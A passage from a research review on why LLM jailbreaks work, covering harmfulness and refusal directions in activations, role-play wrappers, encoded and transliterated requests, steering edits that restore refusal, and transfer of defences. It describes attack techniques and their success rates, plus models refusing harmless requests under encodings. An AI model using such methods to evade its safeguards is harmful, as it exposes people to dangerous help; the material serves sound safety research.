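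The activations grouped by harm at the end of the user's message, where harmful requests that the model went on to answer lay closer to refused harmful requests than to answered harmless ones. They grouped by behaviour at the end of the whole prompt, so the same harmful requests lay closer to the answered harmless ones there. The **harmfulness direction** is the difference between the average activations for harmful and harmless requests at the end of the user's message. Zhao and colleagues found that its cosine similarity with the refusal direction was only about 0.1 in Llama 2.

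Adding either direction makes a model refuse harmless requests, so that test can't tell them apart. Zhao and colleagues instead described a user's request to the model and asked whether it could cause harm. The model had to answer "Certainly" or "No". These were the results for one harmless and one harmful request:

| Request | No edit | Harmfulness direction | Refusal direction added |
|---|---|---|---|
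| Harmless (baking a cake) | No | Certainly (added) | No |
| Harmful | Certainly | No (subtracted) | No |

The harmfulness direction changed the model's judgement in both cases. With the refusal direction, the result for the cake is ambiguous because "No" is both the correct answer and a typical refusal word. The harmful request is more informative. If the refusal direction represented harm, adding it should have kept the answer at "Certainly", but the answer changed to "No".

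This leaves some doubt about the name "refusal direction". A reader of the researchers' online summary pointed out that answering "No" to a question is different from declining to answer. Zhao and colleagues replied that the name describes what the direction does, and that it may work shallowly, by making refusal words more likely.

Zhao and colleagues then placed jailbreak prompts on both scales. The jailbreaks generally suppressed the refusal signal, but the harmfulness signal remained strong for some of them. A detector that used only the harmfulness signal in Qwen2 classified 75% of persuasion prompts correctly, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3 8B, a separate model trained to detect unsafe content. The harmfulness signal therefore persisted in many persuasive rewrites, though not all. They also found that the harmfulness direction varies more between kinds of harm than the refusal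 direction does, so a single averaged direction may miss some harms that the model represents.

### Three attacks with different effects

Earlier work had suggested that a loss of the harm signal explains only some jailbreaks. Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, found that jailbreaks weakened the signal most in Vicuna 13B and much less in MPT 7B. On Qwen 14B, one persona attack weakened it relatively little but succeeded 96.88% of the time. They had checked their harmfulness direction by showing that adding it caused refusals, but adding the refusal direction also causes refusals, so they may have measured a mixture of harm and refusal.

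Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, measured the two signals separately in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Following Zhao and colleagues, they read harmfulness at the end of the user's message and refusal in the template tokens after it. They tested one persona attack, one attack in which another model rewords the request, and one that puts the request into computer code. For the attacks, they used only prompts that had succeeded:

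| Prompt | Harmfulness signal | Refusal signal |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | Active | Active |
| Persona attack | Active | Suppressed |
| Rewriting attack | Suppressed | Active |
| Code-format attack | Suppressed | Suppressed |
| Harmless request | Inactive | Inactive |

The persona attack is the clearest case of a model recognising harm and answering anyway. At the last token of the user's message, after the model has processed the entire frame, its activations still resemble those for a plain harmful request.

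The rewriting attack is harder to interpret. Rewording can soften a request or leave out its purpose, so the harm signal may be weaker partly because the text is in fact milder. Strangely, the refusal signal was active even though the model answered. Either this signal was not enough to cause a refusal, or the direction picked up something else in the reworded prompts.

The results for the code-format attack best fit the idea that the model doesn't notice the harm, since the attack's prompts lay close to harmless ones on both scales. This may help explain why structured wrappers work without a persona, though the test covered only one kind of code wrapper.

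Chua and colleagues also measured the harm and refusal signals during the model's answer, using new directions computed from the first 32 tokens of harmful answers, harmless answers and refusals. The persona and rewriting attacks produced strong harm and refusal signals, like those of ordinary harmful answers. The code attack produced weaker ones. The researchers conclude that models recognise harmful content while writing it, but too late to change their answer. They later trained models to link the two signals more closely.

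That conclusion is plausible, but the method of measurement favours it. Harmful and harmless answers contain different words, so their activations will differ somewhat in any case. The researchers also measured each attack at the token where its signal was strongest. The result shows that the model represents what it is writing, but doesn't establish that it recognised the request as harmful.

The harmful and harmless prompts differ in subject and style as well as harm, which is a problem for the whole comparison. The harmful ones came from AdvBench, a collection of harmful instructions, and the harmless ones from a collection of general conversations. The result also depends on the layer measured. In Llama, the harmfulness and refusal directions were closely aligned around layer 12 and nearly unrelated in the later layers, so measuring only the middle layers would have shown much less separation.

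### The harm signal under role-play

Chowdhury and colleagues wrote a harmless counterpart for every harmful request, with the same topic, grammatical form and type of output, to reduce the influence of subject and style. They used 520 requests from AdvBench and 400 from HarmBench. They presented each request plainly and inside four role-play frames, which they call wrappers: an academic threat analysis, a military briefing, a security exercise and a historical case study. Each frame included a persona, a scenario and instructions for the answer.

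The four models refused 41.0% to 99.4% of plain harmful requests, depending on the model and benchmark. Averaged over the four frames, the refusal rate fell to between 0% and 10.4%.

To see what happened to the harm signal, the researchers subtracted the average activations for the harmless requests from the average for the harmful ones. Call this contrast r for plain requests and d for framed requests. Their score is

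(d·r) / (r·r)

A score of 1 means that the contrast is as strong along its original direction as it was without the frame, and 0 means that nothing remains along that direction. They calculated it at the tokens of the request and again at the template tokens just before the answer. They used only requests that the model had refused when asked plainly, and split them by whether the frame removed the refusal. These are the AdvBench results, averaged over the last quarter of the layers:

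| Model | Refusal, plain | Refusal, framed | Score at the request, refusal lost | Score before the answer, refusal lost | Score before the answer, refusal kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.9% | 5.9% | 0.80 | 0.14 | 0.30 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 52.7% | 4.2% | 0.80 | 0.11 | 0.26 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 96.5% | 5.7% | 0.75 | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| Qwen3 14B | 99.4% | 0.0% | 0.76 | 0.07 | no cases |

Under the frame, most of the harm signal remained at the request, but little did just before the answer. In Llama, the contrast vector at the request was 99% as long as without the frame and pointed in a similar direction (cosine 0.81). Just before the answer, it was 29% as long, with a cosine of 0.47.

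The strength of the signal at the request did not predict whether the model would refuse. In Llama, the score there was 0.80 when the frame removed refusal and 0.83 when it didn't. In Gemma and Qwen2.5, it was slightly higher when the frame removed refusal. By contrast, the score just before the answer was consistently two to three times as high when the model still refused.

Some of the groups in that comparison were very small. In the academic frame, for example, Llama refused only 4 of the 457 requests the researchers compared. But the difference remained when they left out frames with few refusals and measured every group against the same plain contrast.

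### Why the request score is weaker evidence than it looks

The high scores at the request are partly due to the design of these models. A token's activations depend only on that token and the ones before it, so instructions after the request can't affect the activations at the request, however much they affect the answer. The persona and the scenario's introduction come before the request and could have weakened the signal, but most of it remained. The persona result in *HARC* doesn't have this problem, because Chua and colleagues measured harm at the end of the user's message.

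A smaller contrast just before the answer also has two possible causes. The harmful request may look less harmful at that point, or its harmless counterpart may look more harmful inside a military briefing. Some evidence supports the second cause. When Llama received harmless requests inside the security exercise, without the persona, a judge model marked 31.4% of its answers as harmful help. The judge may have been wrong about many of these, but the frames may also have drawn harmless requests towards harmful subjects.

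For the Llama and Qwen models, the plain prompts included a standard system message that the framed prompts lacked, so this difference may have contributed to the drop in refusal. Gemma's template doesn't accept system messages, and Gemma showed the same pattern in the harm signal.

Even for plain requests, the measured refusal rate depends on how refusals are identified. A phrase-matching screen found that Gemma refused 52.7% of the plain AdvBench requests. In a separate run on 257 of them, a language-model judge found that it refused 98.8%. The screen probably missed many refusals. If so, it also excluded those requests from the analysis of the harm signal.

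Most of these models are small. Chowdhury and colleagues also tried the security exercise on Llama-3.1-70B, which refused 64.8% of the framed AdvBench requests, compared with 8.5% for the 8-billion-parameter Llama. But when the frame did work on the larger model, the signal followed the same pattern, its score falling from 0.74 at the request to 0.07 just before the answer.

### Scenario, instructions and persona

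In a separate experiment, the researchers tested all eight combinations of persona, scenario and instructions with the same system message. Adding the scenario to the instructions raised harmful compliance by an average of 38.4 percentage points across the four models, and adding the instructions to the scenario raised it by an average of 53.7 points.

The scenario and the instructions each had much less effect alone than together. Across the three models in the original version of the experiment, 13.9% of plain requests got harmful help. The scenario alone added 5.4 points and the instructions alone added 12.5. With both, the models complied with 65.8% of requests, compared with about 32% if the effects had simply added up. The combination may work so much better because instructions for a report make little sense without a situation to report on.

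The large effect of the instructions fits the view that safety competes with other objectives, since a refusal would break the instructions. The persona's 12.4-point effect counts against the character view, but the scenario and instructions had already made compliance common in those prompts. A persona can matter a good deal when the rest of the frame is weaker. In the three-model results, it added 31.2 points to a scenario alone and 24.5 points to instructions alone.

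The judge marked about 16% of the responses in this experiment as uncertain. If every uncertain or unclassified response had been counted in the least favourable way, the scenario would still have added 9.9 points and the instructions 17.9. The persona's effect could have been anywhere from −26.5 to +46.3 points, so its direction is less certain.

### Restoring refusal

If the weak signal just before the answer causes the model to comply, strengthening it should make the model refuse again. Chowdhury and colleagues tested this by adding a(r − d) to the activations at that position, one layer at a time. This restores the part of the contrast that the frame removed, and a sets the strength.

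At the best layer and strength, Llama again refused every request in all four frames. Results for other models varied more. Qwen2.5 refused 71.1% of the AdvBench requests in the academic frame, and Qwen3's refusals rose by 99.2 percentage points in the security exercise but by only 0.2 in the military briefing. The opposite edit, removing the plain contrast from the activations for plain harmful requests, also worked on some models, where as many as 96.8% of those requests were no longer refused.

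These results are best cases because the researchers calculated each edit from the same requests they tested it on, and reported the strongest result from many layers and edit strengths. The results show that activations just before the answer can control refusal, but the typical effect is probably smaller.

A later experiment used separate requests to calculate the edit. The researchers took prompts with a scenario and instructions, and shifted the activations towards their average without the scenario. They applied exactly the same shift to harmless requests:

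| Model | Change in harmful compliance | Change in refusal of harmful requests | Change in refusal of harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −54.5 points | +59.2 points | +33.5 points |
| Gemma 2 9B | −71.7 points | +74.6 points | +87.4 points |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −36.5 points | +36.1 points | +13.9 points |
| Qwen3 14B | −13.2 points | +13.9 points | +0.3 points |

This edit would make a poor defence, especially for Gemma, because it also raised refusals of harmless requests. The shift was the same for every request, so it contained no information about which ones were harmful. Yet the table shows that in Llama and both Qwen models, refusals of harmful requests rose by more than refusals of harmless ones. The framed activations must therefore have kept some information that distinguished the two, and that information could still affect the answer. In Gemma, by contrast, the harm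 gap shrank by about 13 points.

*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) found a similar trade-off with another kind of attack on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. A harm signal identified every attacked harmful prompt without false alarms, but adding the signal back also made the model refuse 40% to 50% of harmless prompts.

Chowdhury and colleagues got a more selective result by replacing the output of three attention heads in Llama with the output the same heads had produced for the same request without the scenario. On 258 requests, refusals of harmful requests rose by 62.8 points and refusals of harmless ones by 0.4. However, the replacement output could have brought in information about harm, so the selectivity doesn't show that the framed prompt still contained that information.

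The heads clearly influence refusal, but the researchers could not trace how. Removing the scenario heads' output lowered harmful compliance by 56.2 points, but adding it to a prompt without a scenario raised compliance by only 20.5 points. Tests of which later parts of the model depend on these heads were inconclusive. At least 230 of the 258 test requests had also appeared in earlier analyses, which could have influenced where the researchers looked.

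### Recognition without refusal

The evidence suggests that models recognise harm in role-play requests and answer anyway. In *HARC*'s persona attack, the harm signal was still present when measured after the whole frame. In the role-play study, three of the four models still responded differently to harmful and harmless requests after an identical edit. It is less clear how much of the signal models still use when they start to answer.

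A difference in the activations can exist without affecting refusal. *Question, Then Affirm* (2026) compared prompts in three forms and found that the model's activations differed between the forms from the first layer onward, but predicted refusal well only from about layer 31, and best in layers 50 to 55.

Competing objectives would predict this for role-play, because the frame can lower the odds of refusal without changing the model's assessment of harm. The character view predicts it too, since an unscrupulous character can know that an act is harmful. The harm signal can't distinguish between these two explanations. It does count against the idea that role-play works mainly by making a harmful request look acceptable, which would mean a smaller reward margin in the odds formula. But the margin could shrink while the harm signal stayed strong, because training might reward answering a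 request that looks harmful but has a good professional reason.

Mismatched generalization is also consistent with the result. Safety training may have taught the model to connect harm with refusal only in certain kinds of text, so that it detects harm in a story but does not refuse. Refusal seems to fail in a similar way in less common languages, where the harm signal is present but too weak to trigger it. The stronger claim, that unfamiliar text hides the harm, fits the code-format attack better than role-play. It may also fit some rewriting attacks, although the rewording itself could have made those requests seem milder.

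If models already recognise the harm in role-play requests, reasoning before they answer might not make them much safer. Qwen3 gave harmful help with 97.4% of the framed AdvBench requests without its reasoning mode and 91.1% with it. On HarmBench, the rates were 87.5% without it and 87.9% with it. Chowdhury and colleagues also cite an earlier study of role-play in which models acknowledged the safety risks in their reasoning and then complied.

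## What a low success rate for encodings measures

Maple and colleagues warned that encoded requests may have low success rates in the MLCommons benchmark because models fail to decode them. If so, the low rates are not evidence that safety training extends to encoded text.

### Four ways to fail

Suppose a customer asks the bakery's model for the recipe in cipher and doesn't get it. There are four possible reasons:

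- The model can't read the cipher.
- It can read the cipher but writes about something else, such as the weather.
- It refuses because the message is in cipher, whatever the message asks for.
- It decodes the message, finds a request for the recipe and refuses that.

Only in the last case has the refusal that the model learned in plain English carried over to the cipher.

The earlier formula, r × (1 − f), puts everything that happens after reading into one factor. Splitting that factor in two gives

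P(success) = P(reads) × P(engages given reading) × P(complies given engaging)

A model engages with a request when it either helps with what is asked or refuses that particular thing. An off-topic response, such as one about the weather, lowers the second factor, and so does refusing every message written in cipher. Refusing to share the requested recipe counts as engagement, so it lowers the third factor instead.

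Here are invented numbers for the models of two bakeries:

| Model | Reads | Engages | Complies | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First bakery | 10% | 60% | 50% | 3% |
| Second bakery | 100% | 100% | 3% | 3% |

A benchmark would score the two models as equally safe, but the first gives out the recipe half the time once it engages with the question. If an update let it read every message, attackers' success rate against it would rise to 30%, while their success rate against the second model would stay at 3%.

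The factors are hard to measure separately. A researcher might estimate the third by looking only at requests the model understood, but those may differ from the ones it didn't. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026) had this problem with partly translated prompts. Gemini could recover the full content of 70.4% of them, and the translation affected which ones it understood. The paper therefore uses the results for understood prompts only to check its main estimate.

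### Base64 on small models

*Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs* (Maddula, 2026) separates some of these outcomes. Maddula gave five models with 3 to 9 billion parameters 300 harmful requests, each in plain English and in six altered forms. A judge model classified most of the 10,500 responses as harmful help, a safe response, a failure to understand, or unclear.

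When the requests were in plain English, 22.87% of the responses were harmful, mostly because Mistral 7B helped with 91% of the requests. When they were in Base64, 2 of 1,500 responses were harmful (0.13%). The models misunderstood 65.60% of the Base64 requests and gave safe responses to 32.93%.

Maddula also followed the 343 cases in which a model had given harmful help in plain English. When the same models received the same requests in Base64, they misunderstood 299 and gave safe responses to 34 and unclear responses to 10. Mistral often wrote that it had decoded the message and then answered a different question. For example, it gave a recipe for tomato sauce in response to a request about attacking a database. A measure based only on harmful answers would make Mistral look very safe in Base64, although it had shown almost no reluctance to help in plain English.

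Even many of the safe responses probably came from models that had not decoded the request. Llama 3.1 8B gave no harmful help with Base64 requests and misunderstood 27% of them, so at least 72% of its responses counted as safe. But in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) left this model out of their Base64 test because they found that it can't decode Base64. Most of its safe responses must therefore have been reactions to the format.

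The boundary between safe and misunderstood is also uncertain. A human annotator checked 29 responses that the judge had marked as misunderstood, all to the three hardest forms. The annotator agreed on 19 and considered 6 safe and 2 harmful.

Orgad and colleagues tested two larger models that can read some Base64, Qwen2.5 14B and 32B. They scored the answers from 0 to 1 with StrongREJECT. The averages for Base64 were 0.139 and 0.112, compared with 0.088 and 0.095 for plain English. The increase for the 32B model is smaller than the variation between runs. A minority of answers accounted for most of the total score, with about a fifth scoring above 0.3.

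Base64's scores are low, but not always lower than role-play's. A widely shared role-play prompt in English averaged 0.039 on the 14-billion-parameter model and 0.171 on the larger one, so Base64 scored higher than role-play on the first and lower on the second. Role-play had a clearer effect when added to translated requests, raising the average across ten languages, including English, from 0.064 to 0.150 on the smaller Qwen model and from 0.066 to 0.337 on the larger one.

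### Text that models can read but don't act on

A model may fail to engage even with text it can read. Bin Safi (2026), in *Recoverable but Unused*, tested ten open models with 1 to 27 billion parameters on 200 harmful requests, each written in six ways. Three were ordinary Arabic, Hindi and English. The others were Arabic in the Latin letters people often use online, Hindi in a fixed Latin transliteration, and English with digits in place of some letters. The English version with digits is useful because the models clearly know English, so a gap in language coverage can't explain a failure.

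A judge model classified all 12,000 responses:

| How the request was written | Refusal | Off topic | On topic | Unusable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 93.2% | 1.2% | 5.6% | 0.1% |
| Arabic in Latin letters | 25.4% | 64.2% | 5.0% | 5.5% |
| Hindi | 92.5% | 1.4% | 5.8% | 0.2% |
| Hindi, transliterated | 31.8% | 57.5% | 8.7% | 2.1% |
| English | 98.0% | 0.1% | 2.0% | 0.0% |
| English with digits | 47.8% | 51.8% | 0.4% | 0.0% |

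Rewriting requests cut refusals by 50 to 68 percentage points, but off-topic text replaced most of the lost refusals, so counting every response without a refusal as a success overstates how well the attack worked. A second judge found specific, usable harmful content in 116 responses, or 1.0%. Judging by the rates for each model, 50 of these came from rewritten requests and 66 from ordinary ones, so rewriting produced no more usable harmful help than asking plainly.

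The responses were limited to 96 tokens, so some might have become harmful if they had continued. In a smaller test of rewritten requests with a 256-token limit, Bin Safi found specific harmful content in 1.5% of 750 responses.

The models may have produced the off-topic text because they couldn't read the rewritings. To test this without giving them a chance to refuse, Bin Safi showed each rewritten request beside four possible meanings in the ordinary script and recorded which answer letter the model assigned the highest probability. The wrong options were worded similarly to the right one, and each question appeared four times, with the right answer in a different position each time. Bin Safi excluded any pairing of model and rewriting where the model couldn't reliably pick out even an exact copy of the text.

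In all twelve remaining combinations, the model identified the meaning of the request more often than it engaged with it, by 22.0 to 80.5 percentage points. For example, Qwen3-4B identified the meaning of 78.5% of the requests in Latin-letter Arabic but engaged with only 4% of them. When the options were in English, so that the model could not match the letters by sound, the gaps were 15.0 to 53.5 points.

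Choosing from four meanings is easier than working one out, so the test may overstate how well the models read. In a stronger test, five models put each request back into its ordinary script, then received their own version as a new request. Refusal rose in 11 of the 15 combinations of model and rewriting. With transliterated Hindi, Gemma-3-4B refused 34% of the requests as written and 86% after decoding them, compared with 100% in the original Hindi. The model produced the decoded requests itself, so it could have used the same information to refuse the first time.

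Decoding the request first helped less when the model decoded it badly. For Latin-letter Arabic, the best gain was 10 points. Llama-3.2-3B did worse on English with digits, where its refusals fell from 74% to 42%.

These results make the first two factors in the formula hard to separate, because a model that can decode a text when asked may not decode it while answering. Even when a model had identified a request's meaning in the multiple-choice test, it refused that request only 18.0% of the time, compared with 8.1% for requests it had not identified. Aziz and colleagues describe a similar distinction in less common languages. They note that a model with no information about harm in a language needs to learn that information, while a model that has it but doesn't act on it may need only a small adjustment.

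### Whether the same mechanism produces the refusals

Bin Safi also tested whether the remaining refusals of rewritten requests depend on the usual refusal direction, by computing that direction from requests in ordinary script and removing it while the models answered rewritten requests they had refused. For Latin-letter Arabic, this turned 45% to 100% of the refusals into compliance in three Gemma models, while removing a random direction had no effect. When those models engaged with the text, they apparently refused it in much the same way as ordinary Arabic.

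The result was different for English with digits, where removing the English direction ended 12 of 41 refusals in Gemma-2-9B and none of 46 in Llama-3.2-3B. Bin Safi concludes that models that read a rewriting well may refuse it through something this direction doesn't capture.

The evidence for that conclusion is mixed. In Llama, removing the direction ended only 22% to 30% of refusals even in plain English, so the drop to zero is from a low starting point. In one test on Gemma, removing it ended similar shares of refusals in plain English (26%) and with digits (29%). In another test, which used word matching and a neighbouring layer, the shares were 93.5% in plain English and 25.5% with digits.

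*How Alignment Routes* (Frank, 2026) suggests why a model might not act on a meaning it can recover. Frank studied refusal and political censorship in three small models and traced part of the process to an attention head near the middle of each. When this head receives a signal of sensitive content, it helps start a refusal signal that later heads strengthen. Frank then encoded the requests with a substitution cipher and included examples in the prompt from which the model could learn it. The signal of sensitive content fell by 66% to 88%, and the models mostly treated the prompt as a puzzle to decode.

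In one of the models, Phi-4-mini, ciphered requests produced a signal similar to that of harmless ones at the layer where the head operates. The signal rose above that level only in later layers. The model may therefore decode the request after the point where refusal normally starts, though Frank notes that the later rise could also come from processing the cipher itself.

When Frank copied the head's activation from the plain version of each request, an automated check found refusals in 58 of 120 responses, up from none. The same edit produced no refusals in Qwen3-8B, but that model had refused only 9 of the 120 plain requests.

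### Harmless requests in the same format

The harm gap, the difference in refusal between harmful and harmless requests, can separate refusing a request from refusing its format. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, measured it with 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on matching themes. Their main encoding replaced some letters with near-identical ones from another alphabet, inside a template that announced the encoding. These are the refusal rates and harm gaps for four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters:

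| Model | Harmful: plain | Harmful: encoded | Harmless: plain | Harmless: encoded | Gap: plain | Gap: encoded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.00 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.11 | 0.30 | 0.81 | 0.61 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.16 | 0.48 | 0.79 | 0.45 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.38 | 0.91 | 0.01 | 0.63 | 0.37 | 0.28 |

When requests were encoded, Llama refused harmless ones as often as harmful ones, so its refusals no longer depended on what the user asked for. Qwen's refusals still largely depended on the request. Mistral refused far more harmful requests when they were encoded, but it also refused many more harmless ones. If we looked only at encoded harmful requests, Llama would look like the safest model and the other three would look almost identical.

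Poor reading doesn't easily explain these differences. The models could decode most of the text when asked. Across four encodings, they also decoded harmful and harmless requests about equally well, with rates that differed by at most 2 points in 15 of 16 comparisons.

However, the judge in this study also counted responses as refusals if they only repeated the request or had nothing to do with it. In a check on 200 responses, two other language models estimated that 63% and 49% of the judged refusals were of this kind. Zhang and colleagues excluded encodings for which repeated text would noticeably change the harm gap, but this didn't remove irrelevant answers. Llama's zero gap therefore shows that the model stopped treating harmful and harmless requests differently, but in some cases it may have written about something else instead of declining.

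### The template and the choice of encoding

The encoded prompts differed from the plain ones in both their altered letters and the template around them, so Zhang and colleagues tested unaltered text inside the same template. The template alone raised Llama's refusal rate for harmless requests from 10% to 83% and lowered its harm gap from 0.83 to 0.16. Most of the apparent reaction to the encoding was therefore a reaction to the template's announcement that the text was encoded.

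Qwen behaved differently. The template barely changed its harm gap, from 0.82 to 0.80, and the altered letters then reduced it to 0.55. In Tülu, the template accounted for most of the loss. Mistral's gap rose with the template alone and fell when the letters changed. (These figures come from a separate run, so they differ slightly from those in the table above.)

Blanket refusal can depend on the encoding, even within one model. The second encoding used Unicode's mathematical bold letters. Llama refused 59% of harmful requests and 41% of harmless ones in this encoding, so its gap was 0.18 instead of zero. Qwen kept a gap of 0.77. Mistral couldn't read the letters, and the judge counted all its responses as refusals.

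Tülu's result with the bold letters is the study's best evidence for mismatched generalization. The model could decode all the text and refused only 6% of the harmless requests, but it refused just 44% of the harmful ones, compared with 95% in plain English. Much of its refusal behavior did not carry over to an encoding it could read. Zhang and colleagues did not report how harmful the resulting answers were, because their judge of attack success also flagged 61% to 70% of responses to plain harmless requests.

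### How the harm gap changed during training

The developers of Tülu 3 released versions of the model from successive stages of its training, all built on the same base model. Zhang and colleagues tested three of them with the look-alike letters:

| Training completed | Plain harm gap | Encoded harm gap | Shortfall | Refusal of encoded harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating example answers | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
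| Learning from preferences | 0.79 | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.80 | 0.46 | 0.34 | 0.94 |

The encoded harm gap rose by 0.26 over the whole process (95% interval 0.14 to 0.38). Training therefore improved the model's behaviour on encoded text, mainly by reducing refusals of harmless requests from 79% to 48%. But the plain gap improved by almost the same amount, so the shortfall barely changed. A benchmark with only harmful requests would not have shown the improvement, because refusals of those fell slightly, from 99% to 94%.

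This result comes from one training recipe and one encoding, with 100 requests of each kind, but it counts against the idea that training has no effect on text outside its examples, since the encoded gap rose. It also counts against the idea that refusal spreads fully to whatever the model can read, because the shortfall would then have closed.

### What the ranking can still mean

Encoded requests get attackers little usable harmful help from small models, but this low success rate doesn't show that safety training covers ciphers better than stories. A model can understand nearly every story, so a story that fails has usually been refused, whereas ciphers often fail because the model never understood the request. For the same reason, their low success rate is weak evidence against mismatched generalization.

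Base64 requests probably failed on most of the small models because the models couldn't read them. That explanation fits the lighter rewritings poorly, since several models could decode them when asked. Some requests also failed because the model refused their content, as Qwen2.5 7B kept most of its harm gap under both encodings that Zhang and colleagues could use.

It is unclear how these results would change as models get better at reading encoded requests. The largest models in these studies had 27 and 32 billion parameters, far below the frontier. Across the ten models in Bin Safi's results, those that engaged more with harmless requests in Latin-letter Arabic also refused more of the harmful ones, with a correlation of 0.96. Gemma-3-27B, the largest of the ten, engaged with 88% of the harmful requests and refused 74%. It gave specific harmful help with 4.0%, the highest rate of any model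 for that rewriting. If it had engaged with every request and given such help with the same share of those it engaged with, the figure would have been about 4.5%, so better reading alone would not have made this attack very successful.

Attack success in a given language also depends on how well the model understands that language. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) found that Qwen3 32B's comprehension score fell from 0.99 in English to 0.08 in Yoruba. The study attributes the low attack success in Yoruba mainly to models failing to engage. Nearly all the models understood Nigerian Pidgin better than Yoruba, and in Pidgin, models with higher comprehension gave fewer harmful responses (r = −0.76).

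For a more capable model, failure to understand the prompt may have little effect on attack success rates. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) removed Grok's responses that were blocked or showed misunderstanding, and the success rates in four languages changed by less than one percentage point. Attacks succeeded 22.0% of the time in English and 12.3% in Bengali, so misunderstanding did not cause Bengali's lower rate.

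Ciphers are less natural than Bengali, but the shrinking jailbreak tax suggests that frontier models can now read many of them. Fixed templates very rarely succeeded in Franco's test of Opus 4.8, but those results came only from harmful requests, so they can't show whether the model refused because of the content or the format. Sending harmless requests in the same ciphers would help separate the two.

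## Whether training against one kind of attack protects against others

Whether training against one kind of attack protects against others depends on whether they exploit the same weakness. If all jailbreaks did, training a model to resist harmful stories would also protect it against personas, data-file wrappers and ciphers. On the competing-objectives view, a larger reward for refusing should help against any attack that works by adding instructions. On the character view, keeping the model in its assistant role should stop personas but do little about ciphers. The mismatched-generalization view gives the least reason for hope, because each form of text that safety training missed might need its own examples.

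### Shared and separate mechanisms

In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery calculated a *jailbreak vector* for each type of attack by averaging the changes that the attack makes to the activations at a middle layer. They then subtracted one of these vectors from the activations while the model answered. They tested only attacks that had already succeeded, so the success rate started at 100%.

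A vector from one type of attack also stopped most attacks of other types. The average success rate fell below 14% for every vector on all four models, and below 1% on Qwen 14B, while a random vector of the same length left the rate at 57% to 71%. Adding jailbreak vectors to harmful requests led the models to give harmful answers 27% to 93% of the time, compared with 0% to 19% for a random vector.

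Different attacks therefore seem to have something in common, perhaps that they weaken the model's refusal signal. But the subtraction test used only successful jailbreaks, so it can't show whether subtracting the same vectors would also make a model refuse harmless requests. Some milder disguises, such as splitting a request into pieces, did share the effect, but the researchers left out Base64 and ROT13, so the result is little evidence about ciphers.

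Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, found much less in common among attack types. They applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests and trained probes (small classifiers that read a model's activations) to predict from the end of the prompt whether an attack would succeed. When training and testing used the same attack types, accuracy was about 70% or higher on all five models. When the researchers left one attack type out of training and tested the probes on it, average accuracy on four of the models was 41% to 64%, often no better than guessing. The exception was Ministral 8B, which had no explicit safety fine-tuning.

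Both results can be right. Suppose each attack weakens the refusal signal by the same amount and also adds something of its own, such as the features of a story. The change that attack i makes to the activations is then

v_i = −c r + u_i

where r is the refusal direction, scaled to length one, c is the size of the shared effect, and u_i is the part peculiar to that attack. Subtracting v_1 from a prompt that uses attack 2 leaves a change of u_2 − u_1. The shared part has cancelled, so the refusal signal is back to normal. But a probe trained on attack 1 may have learned to look for u_1, which attack 2 doesn't contain.

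Suppose each jailbreak vector is the sum of a shared part along r and a part specific to that attack, both of length c. If the specific parts are at right angles to r and to each other, any two vectors have a cosine similarity of c²/(c² + c²) = 0.5. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* measured similarities mostly between 0.4 and 0.6. The real mechanisms are more complicated than this, since Chua and colleagues found that a persona attack suppressed the refusal signal while a rewriting attack suppressed the harm signal. Kirch and colleagues also acknowledge that there may be universal features their probes could not detect.

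Detection can transfer very well on a narrower problem than jailbreaking. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) reports a detector for attempts to extract a developer's hidden instructions. It caught 99.98% of attacks from families left out of its training, with no false alarms. These attacks all have the same goal, which may give them shared features that the detector can pick up, whereas jailbreaks can be used to request almost anything.

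### Role-play training and combined attacks

Claude v1.3 resisted role-play attacks but remained vulnerable to several other kinds, so Wei and colleagues concluded that training against one kind of attack is not enough. The model refused even a harmless control request when it was placed inside the role-play prompts. This suggests that it had learned to react to how those prompts looked, which would explain why the training gave so little protection against other attacks.

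There was only one control request, though, and the prompts were widely shared jailbreaks. The result doesn't show that Claude refused ordinary fiction.

Wei and colleagues suggest that combinations of simple attacks may be the hardest to defend against because there are so many. Ten techniques can form 1,013 combinations of two or more, so a developer can't train on each one. Shida, Imai and Kansa (2026) tested OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b in *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* and found that one technique alone succeeded in one of seven categories of harm, while a combination succeeded in five.

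A successful combination of techniques doesn't always mean that training failed to generalize. Suppose, for illustration, that a model's odds of refusing a request are 50:1, and each of two techniques divides those odds by 10. With either technique alone, the odds are 5:1 and the attack succeeds about 17% of the time. With both, the odds are 1:2 and the attack succeeds about 67% of the time. Each technique has the same effect as before, so together they divide the odds by 100. To show that the combination itself was the problem, a researcher would have to find a success rate higher than the separate effects predict.

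### Defences tested on unfamiliar attacks

A better test of transfer is to train a model on one set of prompts and attack it with others. Chua and colleagues did this with HARC, which trains a model to activate its harmfulness and refusal directions together. For each harmful prompt, the training adds a penalty

max(0, m − p_harm) + max(0, m − p_ref)

Here p_harm and p_ref are the cosine similarities between the activations and the two directions, and m is the level that both should reach. If m is 0.5 and the similarities are 0.6 and 0.1, the penalty is 0.4, all of it from the low refusal similarity. For harmless prompts, the training penalises any positive similarity instead. A similar penalty applies while the model writes its answer, and another term keeps its behaviour on harmless prompts close to the original.

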